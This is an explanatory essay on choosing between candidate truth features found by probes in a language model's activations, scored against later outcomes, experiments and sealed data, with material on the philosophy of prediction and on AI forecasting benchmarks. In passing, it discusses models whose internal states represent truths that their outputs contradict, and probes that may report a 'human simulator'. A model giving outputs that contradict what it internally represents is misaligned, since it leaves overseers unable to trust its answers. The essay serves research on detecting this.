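# Using later outcomes and new experiments to choose between candidate truth features in a language model

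## Truth-like features in a language model and the problem of choosing one

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Keeping track of which statements are true makes much text easier to predict, and researchers have found information about truth in the internal states of such models, sometimes even when the model's output is false. They would like to read that information directly, especially on questions where nobody can check the output. But a search through the internal states may find several features that behave as truth should. These features mostly agree on questions people can check, and where they disagree, people often do not know the answer.

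One way to choose between candidate truth features is to record each feature's output on the same questions before anyone knows the answers, then score those outputs once the events have happened or the experiments have finished. The questions might concern a flood next spring or a sealed data set.

### Reading a truth value from activations

As a language model processes a passage, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers can use statements labeled true or false to adjust the probe's weights, without changing the model's own, until the probe's output is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones.

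The labels come from people, though, and a model may have information that its users lack. A probe that matches the labels perfectly may therefore report either what the model internally represents as true or what a well-informed person would say. Paul Christiano and colleagues drew this distinction in 2021, when they posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and their names for the two cases are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, calls the first a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

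People disagree about whether language models believe anything. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set this dispute aside because something in the weights leads to consistently successful predictions, and they consider that worth finding. Here, "belief" means only whatever in the weights leads to those predictions.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to search for it without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher keeps the activations at the last fragment of text. All the "Yes" versions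 share a trace of the word "Yes", which would be the easiest thing for a probe to pick up, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and does likewise for "No". It then fits a linear probe, which gives a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, by making the following loss as small as possible on average over the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

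The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would make this term zero. The second term penalizes that probe, because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 whether or not cats are mammals, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. The loss is 0.25 for a probe stuck at 0.5 and zero for a probe that gives 1 and 0.

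The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the method's probe on its activations did not fall. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) later reported a similar result, finding representations of knowledge that persist in contexts where the model has been trained to output something else.

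The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation scored higher on the test set. This uses a little information from the labels and guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%.

### Why several features pass

A candidate feature is a readout of a model's activations that scores statements as true or false and passes the consistency checks truth should pass. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the checks in contrast-consistent search exclude very little. Any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, defines a probe that passes them. With this rule, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version of a question and 0 for the "No" version when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms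 of the loss are zero, even though the probe only detects whether the number of letters is even.

Their second theorem shows that any fitted probe can be changed to follow any target rule on every question without changing its loss, under a version of the loss that treats true and false symmetrically. The change is to replace each of the probe's two outputs with one minus itself on every question where the probe and the rule disagree.

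Both results show that such a probe exists. They do not show that training would find it or that a linear probe could express it, as Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly. How much a linear probe can express depends on how the model arranges its information. In one extreme and rather unlikely arrangement, each of d facts has its own direction and its negation points the opposite way. A linear probe can then mark the facts true or false in any combination, so there are 2^d consistent probes, or more than a million for twenty facts.

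What happens in practice is therefore an experimental matter. Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, and with film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance. Two simpler clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points. Next they inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion in place of the review's sentiment. (They caution that the probe may only be registering whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, which requires no representation of Alice.)

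A third version left the opinion unstated. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice identified the topic of each text correctly, except that she got texts about companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting point. The same model, data and loss had produced two different candidates, and the loss was no basis for choosing between them.

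Farquhar and colleagues also found that principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores consistency, gave answers close to those of contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the consistency condition contributed little to the choice of feature.

Work with labelled examples supports the idea that a model can represent more than one point of view at once. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which, for example, a coworker swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk, and the barista either sees it or does not. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The probes could tell what was really in the pitcher from many of the heads. From a smaller group in the middle layers, they could also tell what the barista believed was in it, with more than 80% accuracy on validation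 examples. The stories supplied all the facts, so the probes for the pitcher's real contents were picking up reading comprehension, not necessarily the model's beliefs about the world.

A probe's results also depend on the wording of the prompt. On questions built around common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from their probes when the prompt described a careful Professor Smith, or simply asked for a literal reading, but there is no principled way to decide which prompt brings out the model's knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no unsupervised method that performs reliably under realistic stress tests. Probes trained on labels can be sensitive to wording too. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues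 (2026) fitted a linear readout to labeled answers under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" It scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the score dropped to 0.650. Removing the directions that vary with the instruction brought it back to 0.802. In practice, then, a candidate consists of a probe and the exact prompt under which it reads the activations.

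### How long the list of candidates is

Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, expected the list of truth-like features to be short. His argument is about future models that know more than any person, and it rests on four hypotheses. First, such a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Second, researchers can find all of them, perhaps by searching for one, then for another that passes the same checks but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Third, one of the features will be whether a statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell. Fourth, researchers can identify that feature without supervision.

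The last step looks small when measured in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so k bits can identify one item among 2^k. Burns imagined one to three bits remaining at this stage, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

Burns argued for the first hypothesis on the grounds that representing whether a claim is true, and whether a person would think it true, helps a model predict text. Representing whether one particular celebrity would think it true seldom helps. He supported the third with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt lists very hard questions, beyond any human but within the model's knowledge, each followed by the right answer. A good predictor should continue with right answers, which requires it to represent which answers are right. Burns put the probability that future models will represent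 truth in this way at about 75 to 80%, though much of that depended on allowing that some adjustment of the prompt or the training might be necessary.

Farquhar and colleagues disagreed about the number of truth-like features. Text on the internet comes from people with many different politics, cultures and superstitions, and features that represent each group's beliefs would help a model predict it. They also doubted that stricter consistency checks would rule out many of these features, because a simulated person's beliefs will tend to pass them too. Neither argument rests on a count of such features in a real model, so the number is still unknown.

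In a test by outcomes, an incomplete list of candidates is probably a bigger problem than a long one. Choosing one candidate from the list takes only ten bits of information, but if the search never found the feature that represents the model's own belief, the winner will be a different feature with a good score.

### Choosing by confidence

The own-belief candidate tracks what the model itself takes to be true, and the human-belief candidate tracks what well-informed people take to be true. Burns suggested a way to tell them apart without labels. By assumption, the model knows more than people do, so there should be hard questions that only the model can answer. On those questions, the human-belief candidate should be near 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the own-belief candidate should give a confident yes or no, which identifies it as the model's belief.

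However, informed people are often confident about things they have wrong. A panel of engineers may put 90% on a bridge design passing its load test, and a candidate that tracks their view will also give 90%. Such mistakes are most likely where people think they have all the relevant facts but have overlooked something subtle, and in those cases the model's own view would be especially valuable. Burns replied to this objection that the tester can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. That may well work, but it limits the test to an unusual kind of question. The tester also has to guess which questions the model can answer, since both candidates should give probabilities near 0.5 on a question it can't.

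A reading of 0.5 indicates ignorance only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about half of the statements it scores at 0.5 are true. Burns and colleagues listed calibration among the improvements still to make. Their loss also works against the test, because its second term penalizes 0.5 on every question in the fitting set. If that set includes questions whose answers people don't know, the search will tend to push even a human-belief probe toward a confident answer.

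And confidence is no guarantee of accuracy. A feature that gave firm and worthless answers to every hard question would pass.

### Why checkable labels do not decide it

Adding more labels may do little to settle the choice between the own-belief and human-belief candidates, because the labels that people can check fall mostly on questions where the two agree. Suppose both get the same 9,800 of 10,000 arithmetic and geography questions right and miss the same 200. The labels then fit both equally well, and another 10,000 of the same kind would not help. Labels on questions where the candidates differ can even favor the wrong one. If the labelers share the common view and it is mistaken, each label counts in favor of the human-belief candidate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a closely related problem. A probe fitted only in contexts where the model answers truthfully cannot distinguish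 the correct answer from the model's output, because the two are the same there. The paper recommends adding labeled examples of deception, where they differ. The equivalent remedy here would need questions on which own belief and human belief differ, together with answers that do not come from human belief.

Later events can supply such answers. Labeling time is when researchers collect the human answers they use to find or check the candidates. An outcome is an answer that was unknown at labeling time and is later settled by an event, an experiment or the opening of withheld data.

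### Scoring the candidates

Each candidate gives probabilities, so counting right and wrong answers would ignore how confident each answer was. The usual alternative is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a candidate gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to three events and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. A candidate that gives 0.5 for every event scores 0.25, and one that gives only 0 or 1 and is wrong every time scores 1.

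In an invented example, a team has one model and 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. Its search has produced an own-belief candidate, a human-belief candidate and a record candidate. The record candidate tracks what will be observed, reported or ruled, whether or not it happened, so it differs from the own-belief candidate when, for example, someone has tampered with a sensor. The team has only three probes with neutral names and a column of probabilities from each, and doesn't know which candidate is which.

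Own belief and human belief give the same answer on 950 of the questions. On the other 50, the disagreement questions for that pair, one gives a probability above 0.5 and the other below it. One of these questions asks whether a new alloy will survive 1,000 hours at 700 °C in a laboratory test. Own belief gives 0.85, perhaps because the model has combined results from papers that few people read together, and human belief gives 0.30. If the alloy survives, the squared error is 0.0225 for own belief and 0.49 for human belief. If it fails, the errors are 0.7225 and 0.09.

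An average over all 1,000 questions would hide the difference between the two candidates, so the team needs a separate score for the 50 questions on which they disagree. If the candidates give identical probabilities on the other 950, a gap of 0.20 between their Brier scores on the 50 shrinks to 0.01 over the full set.

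## Why outcomes nobody knows yet are stronger evidence than known answers

The team with 1,000 questions about the coming year could instead score its three probes today on old questions with known answers. That would save a year, but the scores would be weaker evidence for two reasons. First, if the team searched through many features and kept those that matched the known answers, some of the matches may be due to luck. Second, if two candidates give the same answer to a question, knowing the correct answer can't show which candidate is better.

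Testing a feature on labels that the team kept out of the search will expose a lucky match, even if the labels are old. To tell whether the feature tracks what the model believes or what humans believe, the team needs questions on which the model and humans disagree.

### Lucky matches

If 1,024 arbitrary features each answer yes-or-no questions like a fair coin, a given feature has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching ten known answers. On average, one feature in the pool will match all ten. A researcher who searches the pool has about a 63% chance of finding at least one perfect match, even though every feature is worthless. If the researcher then tries that feature on ten fresh questions, the chance of another perfect score is only 1 in 1,024.

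Now suppose that one feature in the pool is always right. After ten answers it has a perfect score, and so, on average, does one other feature by luck. After twenty, the average number of lucky features has dropped to about 0.001, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that a feature with a perfect score is the one that is always right.

Those odds depend on how likely the pool was to contain a good feature. If that chance was only 1%, the odds after twenty matches are about 10 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mention a similar objection to a well-known argument that successful scientific theories must be at least roughly true. Under that objection, the argument commits the base-rate fallacy if nobody knows what fraction of the theories scientists propose are true.

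Known answers can also rule out lucky features. If a researcher scores all 1,024 features on twenty old answers, the expected number that get all twenty right by luck is again about 0.001. The problem arises when researchers pick a feature for its perfect score on ten answers and then cite the same ten answers as evidence for it. They can avoid this by holding back some labels until they have chosen a feature, or by correcting for the number of features tried.

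The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a real case of this kind that the philosopher Deborah Mayo discussed. Researchers compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and found several high correlations. But with so many pairs, some high correlations were likely even if early training had no effect.

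### Questions on which the candidates agree

Suppose the lucky features are gone and two serious candidates remain. Bayes' theorem tells the team how far an outcome should change its view of them. In the form that Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, use, the rule for two hypotheses H and H′ and an outcome E is:

P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)] × [P(H) / P(H′)]

H is the hypothesis that the own-belief candidate gives the right probabilities, and H′ is the hypothesis that the human-belief candidate does. The left side is the odds of H against H′ after the outcome, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome if H is true divided by its probability if H′ is true.

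Both candidates might assign a probability of 0.99 to the claim that whales are mammals. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so the label doesn't change the odds between them, regardless of when it was recorded or when the team obtained it.

On an open question, the probability of a "yes" might be 0.8 under own belief and 0.5 under human belief. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and a "no" has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the team started with even odds, a "yes" raises the probability of H from 50% to about 62%, and a "no" lowers it to about 29%.

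A question about the future produces such a ratio only if the candidate probes give different probabilities. If both give 0.95 that a country will hold its scheduled election next year, the outcome won't help the team choose between them. Even a high ratio shows only that one probe's probabilities fit events better than another's. To conclude that the better probe reads the model's own belief, the team also has to assume that the model has more knowledge about these questions than people do.

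### The debate over prediction and accommodation

A hypothesis accommodates data if someone used the data to build or select it, and it predicts data that it fits even though nobody used them in that way. Predictivists hold that successful predictions support a hypothesis more strongly than accommodations do, and philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, which adds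 to its support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes thought, proposing it before seeing the data added nothing to its support.

Philosophers also found it hard to define new evidence. Imre Lakatos counted a fact as novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. This makes the strength of the evidence depend on when the fact was discovered, which seems irrelevant. For example, astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. Einstein apparently did not use the anomaly to construct the theory, so it seems odd to discount the success because the observations were old. In 1973 Elie Zahar therefore proposed asking whether the theorist had built the theory to fit the fact. Philosophers call evidence use-novel if the theory was not built to fit it.

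John Worrall developed the idea and concluded that data used to set a theory's free parameters cannot also confirm the theory, a rule that Steele and Werndl call "no double-counting". The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work it out from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support that wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but they do not support the assumption itself. If the physicist uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the result of another experiment, with one slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the assumption.

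### Coin tosses and overfitted curves

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, used a thought experiment to argue for prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. People Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at around one half in the first case and near one in the second.

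Maher's explanation is that the successful predictor probably has a reliable method. Someone guessing at random would get 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30, so a reliable method soon becomes the better explanation, even if it seemed very unlikely at first. The person who read back the results has shown no such ability. The advantage of prediction depends on uncertainty about the method, though. If observers already know that the method is completely reliable or random, Maher's argument gives prediction no extra weight, apart from some contrived cases.

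Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternated between tails and heads. In this version, the person who watched the tosses seems about as likely to be right about the next one as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that the timing mattered in Maher's version only as a clue to whether anything connected the results. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (Worrall, 2014) likewise argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

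Maher also cited Mendeleyev, whose 1871 periodic table had 62 elements and gaps for several more. Mendeleyev described three of the missing elements in detail. After chemists found the first two, confidence in the third rose sharply, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. Two elements added to 62 would be too little new data to explain this rise in confidence, so Maher attributed it to the success of the predictions. Historians and philosophers still disagree, and Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that the table also fitted many known chemical facts, which makes it hard to tell what persuaded Mendeleyev's contemporaries.

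Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argued that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, risks overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve that passes through every point will follow the errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it will predict new measurements badly. In their example, a scientist named Penny fits a theory to part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while another, Annie, fits hers to all of it. An observer who knows nothing else has some reason to trust Penny's theory more, because Annie may have overfitted.

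That reason no longer applies if the two theories are the same, or if the observer can inspect them and calculate the risk of overfitting directly. The Akaike information criterion, a standard calculation, takes the log-probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober suggested that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

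### What matters on the Bayesian view

The rule for updating odds does not include dates or anyone's intentions. On this view, only the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis matters, so data that people used to construct a hypothesis can still support it strongly. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws strongly support that hypothesis even though it was based on them.

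Order can still matter if it changes those probabilities. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) modeled a murder case in which the defendant claims to have seen a Samoan man commit the crime. A DNA profile from the scene, which matches neither the defendant nor the victim, is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than from someone in another group. In their model, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 36% if he told his story without knowing about the DNA report, and over 90% if he knew about it.

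The story and the report are the same in both versions, so what matters is what the defendant knew when he spoke. Mortera and Thompson estimate that a guilty man who has seen the report is practically certain to blame a Samoan, while one who has not seen it has about a 5% chance of choosing that lie. They also point out that the defendant's statement comes before the report in the more convincing version, so the newer item is not always the stronger evidence.

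A numerical example from Steele and Werndl comes closer to the choice between probes. Two models give a quantity z in terms of x and y. One has the form ax + by + c and the other has the form dx + ey² + f, without random error. Each has three adjustable numbers, so three measurements are enough to fix them. Given z = 6 at x = 1, y = 2, then z = 8 at x = 2, y = 3, and z = 12 at x = 2, y = 4, the models become:

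z = −2x + 4y

z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7

Both models fit all three measurements perfectly. A fourth measurement gives z = 10 at x = 3, y = 4. The first model predicts 10 and the second predicts about 11.1, so the second is wrong.

The fourth measurement was use-novel, but use-novelty alone was not enough to distinguish the two models. If the scientist had measured at x = 1, y = 5 instead, both models would have predicted 18, and a result of 18 would not have favored either one. Alan Musgrave's definition of novelty accounts for this by counting a consequence of a theory as novel if the best rival theory does not share it. This is nearly the same as requiring a likelihood ratio different from 1.

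### What carries over to fixed probes

By the time of the test, each candidate is a fixed set of weights and a fixed prompt, so it gives the same probability for a flood whether the flood happened last year or happens next year. The date of the outcome therefore doesn't directly affect how strongly the outcome supports one probe over another, as Mill and the Bayesians would expect, but what the team knew while choosing the weights and the prompt does.

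Overfitting is a serious risk for probes that researchers fit with labels. A layer may have several thousand activations, so a linear probe can have more weights than labeled examples. Such a probe can usually reproduce any labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on those examples is no evidence that it detects truth. Contrast-consistent search uses labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true". That decision sets one free parameter in Worrall's sense, so the labels used to make it should not also count as support for the probe.

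Choosing the layer, prompt and random starting point gives researchers further room for accommodation. Worrall, quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions*, complained that any core idea can be made part of a system with the right consequences. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can follow any rule and still pass the consistency checks. Someone who tries fifty layers and prompts on last year's events and reports the best has accommodated those events, even if the weights don't change afterward.

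Maher's argument applies here if we treat the probe as the method. Nobody knows how reliable a probe is on questions that people cannot yet answer, so a run of successes on such questions is evidence of its reliability there.

Keynes's argument gives a reason to prefer a feature that passes label-free consistency checks over a random direction in the activations. Passing is some evidence, before the test begins, that the feature represents truth. But the own-belief and human-belief candidates both pass those checks, so the argument doesn't help choose between the two.

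### Whether machine-learning models predict at all

Pizzochero and Ratti argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) that most successful outputs of machine-learning models are largely accommodations. If that also applies to probes, a probe's correct answer about next year may deserve less credit than it seems to.

Pizzochero and Ratti start from definitions that the philosopher Roger White gave in 2003. A theory accommodates a datum if the theory entails it, the datum is true and someone constructed the theory specifically to entail it. A theory predicts a datum if the first two conditions hold but nobody constructed the theory to entail it. To apply this to machine learning, they replace the theory with a trained model and construction with training, which selects one setting of the weights from all the possible ones. In their view, a correct output on an image outside the training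 set can still be an accommodation, because training selects a model for the patterns in its data and not for individual images. They count the output as an accommodation if the image has only patterns that were present in the training images.

Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate this with a small image-recognition network they trained to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training images were patches of tissue from slides at one Dutch hospital. The network scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, on slides from the same hospital that they had kept out of training. They call this success pure accommodation because those slides have the same tissue patterns and staining as the training slides. The network scored 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. They treat this success as only partly accommodation because the slides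 still share the tissue patterns.

They also measured the distance, in the network's internal representation, between each new patch and the most similar training patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the ten most similar training patches, the median distance was 0.11 for patches from the second hospital that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network thus succeeded mainly on patches that it represented much like its training data.

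A later date did not guarantee unfamiliar material either. In another test, Pizzochero and Ratti used ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, hid 15% of each sequence and had the model fill in the gaps. The median distance for its correct answers was 0.17, still in the lower part of the scale.

The distance measure may be too crude to support all of this. Depending on the number of neighbors, the median distance for correct outputs ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 at the training hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 at the other one. Pizzochero and Ratti read the similarity as further evidence of accommodation, but it could also mean that the measure is barely sensitive to the staining difference on which their argument relies. Calling success on unused slides pure accommodation also overlooks that such success rules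 out one form of overfitting, since a network that had merely memorized its training patches would fail on those slides.

Even if their classification is right, it does little to weaken a comparison between probes. Suppose the own-belief probe gives a flood a probability of 0.8, the human-belief probe gives it 0.5, and the flood comes. Both probes read the same model, and both may depend on patterns from reports of earlier floods. The likelihood ratio is still 1.6 in favor of the own-belief probe, however one classifies the successful answer.

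The tissue example helps explain why the team needs outcomes. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining would do just as well on unused slides from that hospital, and only slides from elsewhere could expose the problem. Labels that a team keeps back are like the unused slides because they contain the labelers' mistakes too, whereas events and experiments are like slides from elsewhere. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that success under changed conditions is what should raise confidence in a model.

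In their results, the network made more mistakes on patches unlike its training data. A probe that beats the others on questions about floods and elections may also do badly on different kinds of questions.

### Sealed old data and future events

Past outcomes can also be good evidence. Suppose a laboratory tested 200 alloys in 2019, locked away the measurements and never analyzed them. If no result reached the model, the team or the people whose beliefs the human-belief candidate tracks, these measurements can distinguish between the candidates as well as new tests can. The candidates must still disagree about some of the alloys.

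Old data do have one advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data scientists used to build a hypothesis are less likely to be fraudulent, because nobody could have manipulated them to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. The same reasoning applies to sealed data that are older than the probes. Mortera and Thompson note that even honest observers can see what they expect to see, so a team that favors one probe may bias measurements it makes after reading that probe's predictions. Those predictions could not have influenced the 2019 measurements, though the technicians who made them may have been biased toward the common view of the time, which would favor the human-belief candidate.

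It is hard to verify that sealed data has stayed sealed. Douglas and Magnus observe that it is easier to show that a prediction came before the evidence than to show that a scientist did not use existing evidence. They imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the result and announces the result as a prediction. A language model adds another difficulty, because its training text may, without the team's knowledge, contain a conference abstract or passing remark that reveals the result.

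Old data that has stayed sealed can therefore serve as well as future events, but the team has more to prove. It must show that no result from the 2019 alloys got into the training text or influenced the choice of probes, while a dated record of the probes' answers is usually enough for a flood next spring.

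## Which outcomes to hold out and what the waiting costs

The outcome of a river forecast for next spring, a furnace test and a locked file of old measurements can all supply answers that nobody knew at labeling time. They differ in how long the team must wait and how much they cost. The team also has to pick outcomes that let the test identify the right candidate. Scoring by outcomes rewards accuracy, so it picks the candidate that tracks the model's own belief only where the model knows more than informed people do.

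### When the model's own belief wins

Take a group of similar questions on which a fraction r of the events happen, and suppose a candidate gives each event the probability f. Its average squared error is:

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term r(1 − r) is the same for every candidate, so the one whose f is closer to r gets the better score. Suppose own belief gives 0.8 on these questions and human belief gives 0.3. If 70% of the events happen, own belief scores 0.22 and human belief 0.37. If only 40% happen, the scores are 0.40 and 0.25. In the second case, a team that took the better-scoring candidate to be the model's belief would be wrong, and more questions of the same kind would make it more confident.

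On some subjects, models still do worse than people. In theory, a model's own belief should never do worse than human belief, because a model that represents what experts think and how often they are right could adopt their opinion whenever it had nothing better. But training doesn't guarantee that it will.

The team doesn't yet know which probe is the own-belief candidate, so it can't check the precondition on that probe. It can instead compare the model's ordinary written forecasts with people's. If the model's are better, the model has useful information that people lack. Worse forecasts would be inconclusive, because a model may have information that its output doesn't reveal.

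### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

ForecastBench is a benchmark on which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on the market questions. On the database questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

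The gap between superforecasters and AI had narrowed quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions that spring, compared with about 0.059 for the best AI.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July claim. It points out in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment between old questions and new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

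The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that season by an average of 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 0.3% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03, or about 18% less probability.

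Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

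Weaker opponents matter less for choosing between candidate features, because the human-belief candidate tracks well-informed people, who are probably closer to the cup's entrants than to superforecasters. Those two groups differ greatly in skill. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. The best AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best people over a few months, and probably ahead of informed people in general.

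The bigger difficulty is that these results are for whole systems, whereas a probe reads one model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialized systems. A team can narrow the gap by putting the same news articles into every candidate's prompt, as long as the articles contain no trace of the outcome. The team should then measure how well the bare model forecasts with that prompt instead of relying on a leaderboard.

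### Three sources of outcomes

The table compares the main sources of outcomes. The last column covers how closely those outcomes resemble the questions for which a team wants a truth feature.

| Source | Delay | Price | Supply | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting questions | Days to years | Almost nothing per outcome | Large and continuous | Often poor |
| New experiments | Hours for software, years for some field trials | From a little computing time to a laboratory's budget | As many as the team can afford | Good, because the team chooses what to measure |
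| Sealed or unpublished data | Short if the data already exist | The cost of finding, guarding and matching the data | Small or irregular | Limited to what others measured |

Forecasting questions take little work to obtain because other people write them, set the criteria for resolving them and announce the answers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that ForecastBench's software collects questions and resolutions every night and keeps drawing new rounds of questions.

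If the team needs human forecasts to check the precondition on its own questions, they will be the main expense. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. When a prediction market lists the same question, the team can use the market price instead for free.

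But the questions are often very different from the ones a team cares about. The Metaculus Cup asked about restrictions on data centers, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude oil. A team that wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver learns little directly from such questions.

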